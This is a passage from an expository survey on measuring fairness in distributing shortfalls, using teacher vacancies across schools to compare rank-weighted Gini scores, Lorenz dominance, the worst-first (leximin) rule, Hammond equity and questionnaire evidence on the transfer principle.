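A narrower range of penalties can settle the choice between P and Q if people agree on where extra vacancies start to do more harm. Any convex penalty whose slope stops rising at a deficit of 4 ranks Q at least as high as P, because the sixth vacancy then adds no more to the penalty than the fifth. Any convex penalty that is a straight line up to 4 ranks P at least as high as Q. If an office's head teachers say that the first four vacancies are equally manageable and the trouble starts with the fifth, the office has a reason to choose P that does not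 depend on the exponent.

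## The view that deficits should be weighted by rank

An additive score depends only on the size of each deficit. A rank-weighted score also depends on where each deficit stands among the others. The office sorts the deficits from largest to smallest, gives each position a weight and adds up the weighted deficits:

W(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest deficit. People who favour these scores think that fairness is about how a school fares compared with other schools. For them, a vacancy at the worst-staffed school matters most because no other school is worse off, and the sixth vacancy there need not do more harm than the first. The score is therefore linear in vacancies as long as the schools keep their order.

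Economists call W a generalized Gini, a name that dates to Weymark's *Generalized gini inequality indices* (1981), and computer scientists call it an ordered weighted average with decreasing weights.

### The Gini weights

The Gini coefficient corresponds to using the odd numbers as weights. For incomes, as Gajdos (2001) explains in *Les fondements axiomatiques de la mesure normative des inégalités*, the highest income has a weight of 1, the next highest 3, and so on. For deficits, the smallest has a weight of 1, so the weights for four schools are 7, 5, 3 and 1, worst first. P = (5, 5, 1, 1) then scores 35 + 25 + 3 + 1 = 64 and Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) scores 42 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 60, so Q is better. Dividing by 16, the sum of the weights, gives 4 for P and 3.75 for Q. Each score is now the mean deficit, 3, times one plus the Gini coefficient, which is 1/3 for P and 1/4 for Q.

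If the office raises the weight on the largest deficit from 7 to 12 and keeps the others, the choice reverses, because P now scores 89 and Q scores 90. Going from Q to P lowers the largest deficit by 1, raises the second by 3 and lowers the other two by 1 each. P is therefore better exactly when w₁ + w₃ + w₄ is greater than 3w₂.

According to Gajdos, the odd numbers struck economists as arbitrary and hard to justify, but they have a simple interpretation. Suppose an inspector picks one of the four schools at random, then picks again, possibly landing on the same school, and reports the larger of the two deficits. Of the 16 equally likely pairs, 7 produce the largest deficit, 5 the second largest, 3 the third and 1 the smallest. The average report is the Gini score divided by 16. In 1980, David Donaldson and Weymark introduced a family of scores with one parameter, which is the number of picks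 when it is a whole number.

| Picks | Weights, worst first | P | Q | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | tie |
| 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4.00 | 3.75 | Q |
| 3 | 37, 19, 7, 1 | 4.50 | 4.31 | Q |
| 4 | 175, 65, 15, 1 | 4.75 | 4.73 | Q |
| 5 | 781, 211, 31, 1 | 4.88 | 5.05 | P |

With one pick the score is the mean deficit, and as the number of picks grows it approaches the largest deficit.

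### Tail sums as building blocks

Since the k-th largest deficit is Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁, regrouping the terms of W gives

W(x) = (w₁ − w₂)T₁(x) + (w₂ − w₃)T₂(x) + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Tₙ₋₁(x) + wₙTₙ(x).

For the weights 7, 5, 3 and 1, the coefficients are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and P again scores 10 + 20 + 22 + 12 = 64. The weights never increase down the list, so no coefficient is negative, and a vector whose tail sums are no larger than another's never has a higher score. If the weights strictly decrease and the last is positive, every coefficient is positive and a strictly dominating vector has a strictly lower score.

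Conversely, if all rank-weighted scores rank x at least as high as y, then x Lorenz-dominates y, because weights of 1 for the k largest deficits and 0 for the rest make W equal to Tₖ. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, derive this result for equal totals from work Menahem Yaari published in 1987. Tail sums thus have the same role for rank-weighted scores as hinge functions have for additive ones. The pairs that officials rank the same way whatever their rank weights are therefore also the pairs they rank the same way whatever their convex penalties.

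Tail sums are convex. Tₖ is the largest total deficit of any group of k schools. In an average of two deficit vectors, each group's total is the same average of its totals in the two vectors, so it is at most the average of their Tₖ values. W is a sum of non-negative multiples of tail sums, so it is convex too.

This structure also makes W practical to minimize. Because Tₖ(x) ≤ kt + Hₜ(x), with equality at the right threshold t, a computer can search for thresholds instead of sorting the deficits. For each k, the program adds a threshold and each school's excess over it as unknowns. Minimizing the score then lowers each right-hand side to the tail sum Tₖ(x). The coefficients must be non-negative, since otherwise the program could lower the score by choosing thresholds that overstate the tail sums.

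Tsang and Shehadeh use rank-weighted measures to build a much wider class of inequality measures, which includes the standard deviation. They prove that each measure in the class is the maximum over some set of rank-weighted measures, and they use this to develop a common method for solving optimization problems with any of them. Similarly, the square root of the sum of squares is the highest value of W among all weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights that give this maximum are proportional to 5, 5, 1 and 1 for P, and to 6, 2, 2 and 2 for Q. Minimizing the sum of squares therefore ranks options the same way as judging each one by whichever of these allowed weights give it the highest W.

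### Units, targets and Weymark's theorem

Unlike sums of powers, rank-weighted scores keep their ranking when the government raises every target by the same number. For example, raising every target by two teachers turns P into (7, 7, 3, 3) and Q into (8, 4, 4, 4), which score 96 and 92 under the Gini weights, still four apart. Unlike sums of exponentials, rank-weighted scores also keep their ranking when the office counts half posts instead of full ones, because this doubles every score.

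Kolm showed in 1969 that no additive score that responds to inequality can have both properties. Gajdos treats this as an argument against separability. The argument is good for anyone who thinks neither the unit nor the target should matter, but an office that considers a deficit of 12 more than twice as bad as a deficit of 6 has no reason to accept it.

Weymark found a condition that can replace separability. Suppose each school has a shortage of mathematics teachers and a shortage of language teachers, and the schools stand in the same order in both. Adding the same list of language deficits to two lists of mathematics deficits should then leave the ranking of the two lists unchanged. For example, adding (3, 2, 1, 0) to P and Q gives (8, 7, 2, 1) and (9, 4, 3, 2), with Gini scores of 98 and 94. Weymark proved that a complete and continuous ranking that ignores the schools' names meets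 this condition exactly when it comes from a weighted sum of the sorted deficits. If the ranking also respects transfers, the weights decrease from the largest deficit to the smallest. The formula is linear because adding the same list to two tied options must leave them tied, which makes the sets of tied options flat and parallel.

The condition covers only lists in the same order because a second shortage can offset the first. If languages add (0, 0, 4, 4), P becomes (5, 5, 5, 5) and scores 80, while Q becomes (6, 2, 6, 6) and scores 92. The ranking reverses, as it should if the office cares about each school's total shortage.

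Gajdos also objects that additive scores use one curve for two purposes. In an additive score for incomes, the same curvature can describe both how quickly extra money loses its value to a person and how much society minds inequality, so changing one changes the other. Suppose each vacancy closes one class, so that the fifth does as much harm as the first. Adding up the harm then gives the total number of vacancies, which is the same for P and Q. With rank weights, the office can keep this linear measure of harm and still object to an uneven distribution. A defender of additive scores can reply, as with Atkinson's index, that the penalty expresses the office's priorities, but the office then needs a reason other than harm for the penalty's shape.

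### Infinite-order Lorenz dominance

Officials who disagree about convex penalties may disagree just as much about rank weights. Golden and Perny (2010), in *Infinite order Lorenz dominance for fair multiagent optimization*, obtain weights without requiring anyone to choose them, by repeating the Lorenz construction. The office computes each option's tail sums, then the tail sums of those sums, and so on. It stops when none of one option's sums is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. Later rounds cannot reverse this result, because adding smaller numbers gives smaller sums.

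Two rounds of summing are enough to rank P and Q. The first round gives tail sums of (5, 10, 11, 12) for P and (6, 8, 10, 12) for Q, which cross. Sorting these from largest to smallest and taking running totals again gives (12, 23, 33, 38) for P and (12, 22, 30, 36) for Q. Q's totals are never larger than P's, so Q ranks higher.

Golden and Perny illustrate the problem with two ways of assigning tasks to five people. The sorted costs are (7, 3, 2, 1, 1) under one assignment and (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) under the other. The uneven assignment has the lower total, 14 against 16, so Lorenz dominance does not rank them. The sums still cross in the second round. In the third round, the sums are 56, 105, 144, 171, 185 for the uneven assignment and 50, 96, 135, 164, 180 for the even one. The even assignment ranks higher because its sums are all lower.

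Each round multiplies the sorted list by the same matrix of zeros and ones. After many rounds, every entry is nearly proportional to the same weighted sum of the original sorted deficits. This sum is an ordered weighted average whose k-th weight is proportional to sin((n + 1 − k)π/(2n + 1)). For four schools, the weights are in the proportions 2.88, 2.53, 1.88 and 1, and P scores 29.9 and Q scores 28.1.

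A few pairs never get a ranking. The vectors (6, 3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 2, 2) have equal scores under these weights, and their tail sums are 6, 9, 10, 11 and 5, 8, 10, 12. The next round gives 11, 21, 30, 36 and 12, 22, 30, 35. In every later round, too, each vector's sums are larger by one in some places and smaller by one in others.

Completing a fair comparison by repeating it produces rather mild weights, although the method looks neutral. The worst-off of four schools counts 2.9 times as much as the best-off, compared with seven times under the Gini weights. The weights are mild because the largest tail sum is always the total, so the total comes first in the list from the second round onward. An official who prefers P has no obvious reason to treat tail sums as if they were deficits in the second round.

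Using the score to choose an assignment can also be hard. Golden and Perny state that finding the fairest assignment is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, whereas minimizing the total cost is easy. Listing the undominated assignments first doesn't avoid the difficulty, because here too there can be exponentially many. Golden and Perny instead rewrite the score in linear form, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible pairing of person and task, and pass it to a commercial solver. They tested this on problems with one task per person and costs from 1 to 20 or from 1 to 1,000, and on assigning conference papers to reviewers, with four times as many papers as reviewers, two reviewers per paper and at most nine papers per reviewer.

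The teacher-transfer problem escapes this difficulty, because its dominant plan minimizes every rank-weighted score.

### When an unaffected school changes the ranking

The two camps disagree most sharply about schools that a decision does not affect. Suppose schools A and B would be short 20 and 4 teachers under one plan and 16 and 11 under another, while school C would be short z teachers under both. The office uses weights of 3, 2 and 1.

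| Shortage at C | (20, 4, z) | (16, 11, z) | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 68 | 70 | (20, 4, z) |
| z = 30 | 134 | 133 | (16, 11, z) |

School C's shortage is the same under both plans, but it determines which plan is better. Compared with (16, 11), the plan (20, 4) adds four vacancies to the larger deficit and removes seven from the smaller. When C lacks no teachers, the larger deficit has a weight of 3 and the smaller a weight of 2, so the weighted total changes by 12 − 14 = −2. When C lacks 30, it takes the top weight and the other two deficits have weights of 2 and 1, so the total changes by 8 − 7 = +1. The ranking switches when C's shortage passes six.

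Additive scores cannot behave this way because they are separable. The Gini weights for three schools (5, 3 and 1) produce the same reversal, with scores of 112 and 113 when z = 0, and 214 and 209 when z = 30. David Newbery proved in 1970 that no additive function reproduces the ranking of the Gini index.

The additive camp considers this a plain mistake. Nothing the office can do for A and B will affect C's pupils, so they have no stake in the choice. Rank weights also create a practical problem, which helped persuade Foster, Greer and Thorbecke to give them up. A district of A and B, with its own weights of 3 and 2, would choose (20, 4), and a ministry that also includes C might have to overrule it.

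Supporters of rank weighting reply that C does affect how badly off A and B are, because being badly off is partly relative. The school lacking 20 teachers is the worst staffed in the area when C has all its teachers, but when C lacks 30, both A and B are better staffed than C. Gajdos compares two income distributions, (2300, 1000, 500, 450, 400) and (2000, 1000, 600, 550, 500). In each, someone with 1,000 francs gives one franc to someone with 500. Under an additive score, the two gifts are equally good. But two people are poorer than the recipient in the first distribution, while the recipient in the second is the poorest of all. The Gini weights make the second gift three times as valuable.

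Kolm's counterexample to separability is less helpful to this view. He compares incomes of (1, 4, 4) with (2, 3, 4), and (1, 4, 3) with (2, 3, 3). Someone might prefer (1, 4, 4) in the first pair and (2, 3, 3) in the second because each has two people with equal incomes, even though the third person's income is the same within each pair. However, a transfer from the person with 4 to the person with 1 turns (1, 4, 4) into (2, 3, 4). Anyone who prefers (1, 4, 4) therefore rejects the transfer principle, and must also reject the Gini weights, which satisfy it.

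The disagreement is narrower than the reversal suggests. In the example, the difference between the two scores stays at −2 for every z up to 4 and at +1 for every z from 20 upward. Changing the common deficit affects this difference only when it changes the rank of the deficits that differ. Supporters of rank weighting therefore accept separability as long as the order of people by deficit stays the same.

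A score can use both size and rank by applying a convex penalty to each deficit and weighting the penalties by rank. Pivato (2019), in *Rank-additive population ethics*, studies a family of rankings that contains both the additive and the rank-weighted ones. Norihito Sakamoto derives a combined score from axioms about how to compare different people's well-being, and notes that it can reflect concern for both relative inequality and poverty. Supporters of additive scores would still object, because unequal rank weights can let school C's deficit determine the choice between plans for A and B.

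### Choosing without knowing one's school

Buchak gives a philosophical argument for rank weights in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. It can be applied to a parent who, like the person in Mosler's account of risk, must choose a staffing plan while their child is equally likely to end up at any of the schools. Under the standard theory of risk, a cautious parent ranks plans by an additive score. Buchak uses a different theory, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse possible outcomes because they are worse than the alternatives. Under this theory, the parent ranks plans by a rank-weighted score even if every vacancy is equally bad. Buchak concludes that everyone's interests matter, but those of the relatively worse off matter more.

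Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that this argument leads to bad choices when a plan's results are uncertain. Suppose, for example, that there are two schools and that a new training college is as likely to open late as on time. Plan A leaves deficits of (20, 4) if the college opens late and (1, 0) if it opens on time. Plan B leaves (16, 11) and (0, 0). With Gini weights of 3 and 1, where a lower score is better, B scores 59 against A's 64 if the college is late, and 0 against 3 if it is on time. But a parent who doesn't know which school their child will attend or when the college will open faces four equally likely deficits under each plan. With weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1, A's list (20, 4, 1, 0) scores 163 and B's list (16, 11, 0, 0) scores 167. The parent would therefore choose A, which is certain to produce the worse distribution.

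An additive score cannot do this, because the score of the combined list is the sum of the scores of its parts. Nebel argues that the method also recommends choices that go against the unanimous preferences of the people affected. The office could avoid the problem in the case above by scoring each possible distribution and then averaging the scores, but it would then no longer be choosing as the parent does. The objection is therefore stronger against Buchak's argument than against rank weights themselves. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

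### Which score fits people's judgements

Neither camp can claim that its main axiom is common sense. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked students at several universities about separability. Gajdos reports that 41% rejected it when it was presented through numerical examples and 56% when it was stated in words. Such answers are unreliable evidence of people's principles. *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* repeated the questionnaire with 132 students in Poland, interviewed some of them, and found several problems that had led students to answer inconsistently.

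Aymeric and Magdalou compared how well the two kinds of score fit people's judgments of inequality. In 2021 they showed a representative sample of 1,028 people in France pairs of income distributions for five people and asked which was less unequal. They kept the 448 respondents who answered all four check questions correctly. For each respondent they fitted an additive score based on powers of income and a rank-weighted score from Donaldson and Weymark's family, each with one parameter for inequality aversion. The rank-weighted score fitted better for 71% of respondents under one estimation method and 68% under another. The additive score fitted better for 20% and 18%, respectively. The median respondent's weights were close to the Gini weights.

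This is the best evidence so far for rank weights, but it does not test the camps' main disagreement. Three of the five starting distributions were (2, 4, 6, 16, 18), (2, 4, 10, 16, 18) and (2, 4, 14, 16, 18), which differ only in the middle income. For transfers among the other four people, each kind of score therefore predicts the same answer in all three cases. The poorest person also always started with 2 and the richest with 18, so the experiment could not easily separate the effect of being poorest from the effect of having very little.

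A sharper experiment would ask people to compare (20, 4, z) with (16, 11, z) twice, first with z = 0 and then with z = 30. Anyone who deliberately changed their answer would be rejecting every additive score. An unchanged answer would be evidence against the weights 3, 2 and 1, and against the Gini weights, but not against all rank weights. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, (16, 11, z) has the lower, and so better, score both times: 86 against 88 when z = 0, and 163 against 164 when z = 30.

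## The view that the largest deficit should come first

The steeper an office makes its rank weights, the more often the largest deficit decides the ranking by itself. Under the worst-first rule, the office picks the option whose largest deficit is smaller. It compares the second largest deficits only if those tie, then the third, and so on. P = (5, 5, 1, 1) ranks above Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) because 5 is less than 6. For goods such as income, economists call this rule leximin.

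A cruder rule compares only the largest deficits. It treats (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0, 0) as a tie, so an office using it could leave fifteen vacancies open for no reason. The worst-first rule, by contrast, never picks a dominated option. Suppose x strictly Lorenz-dominates y, and take the first position where their sorted deficits differ. The tail sums before that position are equal, so if x had the larger deficit there, its next tail sum would be larger than y's, which dominance rules out. The worst-first rule also ranks every other pair, because two sorted lists are either identical or have a first difference.

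The rule is also separable. A school with the same deficit under both plans puts the same entry in both sorted lists, which cannot change which plan has the smaller deficit where the lists first differ. The rule therefore ranks (16, 11, z) above (20, 4, z) for every z. Debreu's theorem does not make it an additive score, because the ranking is not continuous. The rule ranks (6, 0, 0, 0) above (6, 5, 5, 5), but raising the first plan's 6 to 6.01 moves that plan below the second.

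### Rawls, Scanlon and small losses to many people

John Rawls argued that inequality is acceptable only as far as it improves the position of the worst off. As Chen and Hooker summarize the argument, people negotiate the structure of society before they know their own place in it. They could rationally accept a place at the bottom only if whoever was at the bottom would have been even worse off under any other structure. Buchak's argument also starts from ignorance of one's place, but gives the worst off extra weight rather than all the weight. Sen defined a version of Rawls's rule that compares the next worst off when the worst off are tied, and later derived it from axioms in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

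Another argument starts from a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many millions are watching. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out that Scanlon would say this whether or not Jones was the worst-off person. Because the case weighs a large harm against trivial losses, it seems to support a much weaker principle than the worst-first rule.

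However, Fleurbaey and Tungodden had shown in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that the weaker judgement comes close to implying this view. They assume replication invariance, which means that copying every school the same number of times does not change the ranking. Suppose an official thinks that filling three posts at one of the worst-off schools justifies adding a tenth of a vacancy at every well-staffed school, however many there are. Now take 160 schools that each lack 20 teachers and 640 that lack none. Helping the 160 schools one after another leaves each of them lacking 17 teachers and each of the other 640 lacking 16. These 800 schools are 160 copies of a group of five, so the official must also prefer (17, 16, 16, 16, 16) to (20, 0, 0, 0, 0), even though this change fills only three posts and creates 64 vacancies.

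*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2025) derives the full worst-first rule from a stronger assumption. It assumes that for any gain to one person, however small, there is some loss so slight that any number of better-off people should bear it to secure that gain. Worst-first is the only ranking that satisfies this assumption together with replication invariance, anonymity and the condition that every individual improvement counts. But an official who finds the 64 vacancies absurd can reject the assumption about small losses.

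### Hammond equity

The best-known axiom behind the rule is Hammond equity, which the economist Peter Hammond introduced in 1976. Suppose two options differ at only two schools, and the same school is the worse staffed of the two under both options. Hammond equity favours the option that is better for that school, however much the other one loses. It therefore allows a transfer even if only a small part of what one school gives up reaches the other. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) states a restricted version for numbers where larger is worse, and describes Hammond's axiom as a stronger form of one that Sen proposed in 1973.

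Two steps lead from Q, (6, 2, 2, 2), to P, (5, 5, 1, 1). The first reduces the largest deficit by half a post and adds three vacancies at another school, which gives (5.5, 5, 2, 2), an improvement according to Hammond equity. The second fills half a post at the first school and one at each of the last two, which everyone counts as a further improvement. Hammond proved that the worst-first rule is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, ignores which school has which deficit, and counts every reduction in a deficit as an improvement.

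Someone could reject Hammond equity out of concern for equality, not just for the total. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, compare the well-being levels (11, 11, 1000, 1000) and (10, 100, 1000, 1000), where larger numbers are better. Hammond equity favours the first, in which one person is better off by 1 and another worse off by 89. But the Lorenz curves cross, and the first distribution is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures.

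Bosmans and Ooghe also study a weaker axiom, which applies only when one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off. Narrowing the gap between that person and the others always reduces inequality by the Lorenz criterion. Yet the weaker axiom, combined with continuity, anonymity and the condition that a gain for everyone is an improvement, implies the rule that ranks distributions only by how well off the worst-off person is.

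### Ranking without an exchange rate

The worst-first rule requires the office to judge only that six vacancies are worse than five, whereas an additive score requires it to decide how much worse a sixth vacancy is than a second. If the office squares every deficit, P becomes (25, 25, 1, 1) and Q becomes (36, 4, 4, 4), and the worst-first rule still ranks P first. The same holds if the office applies any other increasing function to every school.

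d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that this property is very restrictive. Take a complete ranking that depends only on people's levels of well-being, ignores names, is separable and counts every individual improvement. If it also survives every common increasing transformation, it must be either the worst-first rule or its mirror image, which always puts the best off first. Hardly anyone defends the mirror image. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* similarly uses Hammond's leaky transfers to build a counterpart of the Lorenz ranking for quantities that people can put in order but not add.

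This is a strong argument if the office cannot compare gains. But d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves doubted that the rule requires much less information once people can compare one person's well-being with another's. An office that can count vacancies knows that three filled posts are more than one. It may not know how much harm each vacancy does, but that uncertainty does not justify putting the largest deficit ahead of any gains elsewhere, however large.

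### The limit of steeper penalties and weights

Raising the exponent of an additive score eventually produces the worst-first ranking of any two options. If two lists of n deficits, sorted from largest to smallest, first differ where one has b and the other has a smaller number a, the deficits before that point add the same amount to both scores. With exponent p, the remaining penalties add up to at least bᵖ in the first list and at most n·aᵖ in the second. The ratio (b/a)ᵖ grows without limit as p rises, so it eventually exceeds n, and from then on the score agrees with the worst-first rule. The formal link between the rule and extreme aversion to inequality goes back to Hammond's *A note on extreme inequality aversion* (1975) and to work by Meyer in the same year.

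When deficits are whole numbers, the exponent need not be high. For four schools with deficits of at most 6, the eighth power is enough. The hardest case is (5, 5, 5, 5) against (6, 0, 0, 0), where four deficits of 5 must count for less than one deficit of 6. A lower exponent is enough for smaller deficits, because the ratio between consecutive whole numbers is larger.

| Score | (5, 5, 5, 5) | (6, 0, 0, 0) | Lower score |
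|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh power | 312,500 | 279,936 | (6, 0, 0, 0) |
| Eighth power | 1,562,500 | 1,679,616 | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
| 4 to the power of the deficit | 4,096 | 4,099 | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
| Rank weights 216, 36, 6, 1 | 1,295 | 1,296 | (5, 5, 5, 5) |

If a school could lack seven teachers, the eighth power would no longer be enough, because 7⁸ is less than four times 6⁸. The exponential in the third row works for deficits of any size. *Two Proofs of a Structural Theorem of Decreasing Minimization* (Murota and Tamura, 2025) states the general result for whole numbers, which is that a positive penalty reproduces the worst-first ranking of n entries if each additional unit multiplies the penalty by at least n.

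Rank weights reach the same limit when each weight becomes very large compared with the next. In the last row of the table, each weight is six times the next, which is just enough for four schools and deficits of at most 6. In Donaldson and Weymark's family, the ratio between neighbouring weights grows without bound as the number of picks increases. Asheim and Zuber (2012) prove a corresponding result for infinite sequences of generations in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*.

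Scores that are not separable can have a different limit. According to *Extreme inequality aversion without separability*, extreme aversion to inequality leads such scores to a wider class of rankings that give priority to the worst off. For example, an office that compared the largest deficits first and broke ties in favor of the smaller total would rank (6, 5, 0, 0) above (6, 4, 4, 4). The worst-first rule would rank them the other way.

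If deficits can take any value, no potential reproduces the rule exactly, even for two schools. For every number a between 5 and 6, the option (a, 1) would need a higher score than (a, 0). The gaps between the two scores in each pair could not overlap, so each gap would contain a different rational number. But there are more numbers between 5 and 6 than rational numbers.

A steep exponential score can still come close to choosing the worst-first option. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) studies the equivalent problem for goods. Translated to deficits, its score is the sum of eᶜˣ. The paper proves that the best option under this score approaches the worst-first one as c grows, provided the feasible set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape produced by linear constraints. The two largest deficits are never more than roughly (ln n)/c above their worst-first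 values, but the others can stay far above theirs for arbitrarily large c, even when the feasible options form a line segment.

Steep scores also produce unwieldy numbers. With a thousand schools, an exponential penalty would have to grow a thousandfold with each further vacancy, so a deficit of 6 would carry a penalty of 10¹⁸. Chen and Hooker consider finding the worst-first option in a single optimization impractical for most purposes because the coefficients are so large. The usual method is to minimize the largest deficit, fix it at that value, minimize the next largest, and so on. The Megiddo–Dutta–Ray algorithm works down from the worst-off group in a similar way, as does water-filling, which gives each new unit to whoever is furthest behind.

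### Tiny gains and incurable deficits

Suppose one school lacks six teachers and a thousand others lack five each. The office can either fill a tenth of a post at the first school or fill all 5,000 vacancies at the others. The worst-first rule favours the tenth of a post, because it reduces the largest deficit from 6 to 5.9. The rule would make the same choice however many schools lacked five teachers. Scanlon's case does not support this choice, because here the gain to the worst off is trivial and the losses to the others are large.

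A deficit that is very hard to reduce can also absorb nearly all the resources. Chen and Hooker give the example of a patient with an incurable disease. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that ten patients each fall 12 units short of good health and a hospital has a budget of 108. Nine of them gain one unit of health for each unit spent, but the tenth gains only 1/99. Under the worst-first rule, the hospital spends 99 on the tenth patient and 1 on each of the others, leaving all ten with a deficit of 11. It could instead have cured the other nine by spending 12 on each.

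This is a stronger objection to worst-first as a general rule than to Rawls's use of it. Rawls intended the principle only for the design of social institutions, and only for the distribution of "primary goods", which any rational person would want.

Defenders can reply that the office should set aside deficits that nobody can reduce. The worst-first rule already does this, because such a deficit is the same under every option and the comparison moves on to the next one. Comparing only the largest deficit would leave all the options tied. But the tenth patient's deficit can be reduced, though only with a very large sacrifice. Excluding that patient means deciding that some sacrifice is too large, which introduces the exchange rate that the rule was supposed to avoid.

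A cap on spending has a milder effect. If the hospital spends at most 9.9 on any patient with the incurable disease, the tenth patient's deficit falls to 11.9 and the other nine end at 1.1. The worst-first rule again does better than minimizing only the largest deficit, which would give the hospital no reason to spend the rest of its budget once the tenth patient had reached the cap.

### Thresholds and mixed rules

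People who dislike both extremes want a ranking to meet two conditions. Small losses to the best off should never outweigh a real gain to the worst off, however many people bear those losses. A small enough loss to one person should also be acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that no cycle-free ranking that satisfies replication invariance can meet both conditions, even in much weaker forms.

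One response is to give priority only to people whose deficits exceed a set line. In a version for deficits, the office adds up a convex penalty on the part of each deficit above the line, and uses the total penalty only to break ties. With squared penalties and a line at 4, the hospital would cure the nine patients, because that plan has a penalty of 128 above the line and the equal plan has 1,050. P would still beat Q, with a penalty of 18 against 20. However, the problem of tiny gains returns at the line. Filling a tenth of a post at a school lacking 4.1 teachers would justify taking four teachers from each of a thousand fully staffed schools. Fleurbaey and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial.

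Sakamoto's compromise gives people beyond a threshold a large but finite weight. Applied to deficits, it adds λ times the total excess beyond the threshold to (1 − λ) times the average deficit. With a thousand schools and λ = 0.2, a vacancy beyond the threshold counts as much as 251 vacancies below it. Sakamoto warns that such a score can still favor a great sacrifice by one person. With λ = 0.2 and a well-being threshold of zero, it ranks a society with one person at −100 and a vast number at 200 above one with that person at 0 and the others at 100.

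A proposal by Williams and Cookson, which Hooker and Williams extended to any number of people, puts the worst off first until the loss to others becomes too great. For deficits, the rule counts anyone within Δ of the largest deficit as having that deficit, and everyone else as having their own deficit plus Δ. The office then minimizes the sum. In the hospital example, the rule chooses the equal plan only if Δ is at least about 10.9. But the rule can contradict Lorenz dominance. With Δ = 3, the vector (10, 8, 2) scores 25. Moving one unit of deficit from the second person to the third gives (10, 7, 3), which is more equal but scores worse, at 26. Chen and Hooker report that a related rule, which starts from the total and switches to the worst off when inequality becomes too great, does respect transfers.

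An office could also add the largest deficit to the total, with weights of λ and 1 − λ. P and Q have the same total, so any positive λ favours P. The hospital would cure the nine patients unless λ was above about 0.99. Chen and Hooker object that it is unclear how to choose λ. The weighted sum is a rank-weighted score with extra weight on the first position, so anyone who adopts it has moved to the rank-weighted view.

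Steeper rank weights give the worst off more protection, but how much more depends on the number of schools. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider weights that double with each step towards the worst off. For two schools, these weights rank deficits of (7, 0) above (5, 5), because the weighted totals are 14 and 15 and the lower total is better. Adding an identical copy of each school reverses the ranking, because (7, 7, 0, 0) then totals 84 and (5, 5, 5, 5) totals 75. Even weights that grow by only 1% per step become extreme in a large population. In Sakamoto's example with a million people, they rank raising the worst-off person's well-being from 90 to 100 above keeping 999,000 others at 300 instead of 100, even when the weights apply to the square root of each person's well-being.

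## The objection that a transfer need not make things fairer

Under the Lorenz ranking, convex penalties, decreasing rank weights and the worst-first rule, every transfer is an improvement, or at least no loss, and it does not matter which school has which deficit. Someone who rejects either assumption has no reason to follow a Lorenz ranking, even where the curves do not cross.

### The school left behind

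Suppose four schools lack 6, 5, 2 and 1 teachers, and the office moves one teacher from the school lacking 2 to the school lacking 5. The deficits become (6, 4, 3, 1), which dominates the old vector. But the worst-staffed school still lacks 6 teachers and is now further behind the next-worst, while the best-staffed school has given up no teachers. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) give the same example with incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6. They connect the unease it causes with the philosopher Larry Temkin's work on worse-off people's complaints about inequality, and with the sociological idea of relative deprivation.

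A defender of transfers can point out that, of the six gaps between pairs of schools, two have grown by one each and three have shrunk by a total of four. The Gini coefficient weights all the gaps equally, so it falls. The worst-staffed school lacks six teachers before and after, so its pupils have lost nothing measurable at the school itself. The objector has to hold that the gap between the worst-off school and its nearest neighbour matters more than the others, or that the worst-off school has a right to be helped first.

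### The student questionnaires

Many people share the objector's view, at least when they look at numbers. In 1992, Amiel and Cowell gave a questionnaire to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, who had some training in economics but had not studied the measurement of inequality. One question compared incomes of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), where the middle person has given one unit to the second poorest. The second distribution seemed less unequal to 35% of the students and more unequal to 42%, while 22% thought the two were equally unequal. When the students later read about a transfer described in words, 60% agreed that it reduces inequality, while 24% chose the answer that one cannot tell because the relative position of other people has also changed.

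Later questionnaires varied who gave and who received the transfer. Amiel and Cowell (2000), in *Attitudes towards risk and inequality*, questioned students in seven countries, and Amiel, Cowell and Slottje (2004), in *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?*, questioned students at 17 American universities. The starting incomes were (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). The table gives the share of students who thought the transfer reduced inequality, as reported by Aymeric and Magdalou.

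| Transfer of one unit | Incomes afterwards | 587 students, seven countries | 510 students, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | (3, 5, 9, 20, 29) | 74% | 54% |
| Richest to second poorest | (2, 6, 9, 20, 29) | 61% | 47% |
| Second richest to second poorest | (2, 6, 9, 19, 30) | 48% | not asked |
| Middle to second poorest | (2, 6, 8, 20, 30) | 40% | 34% |

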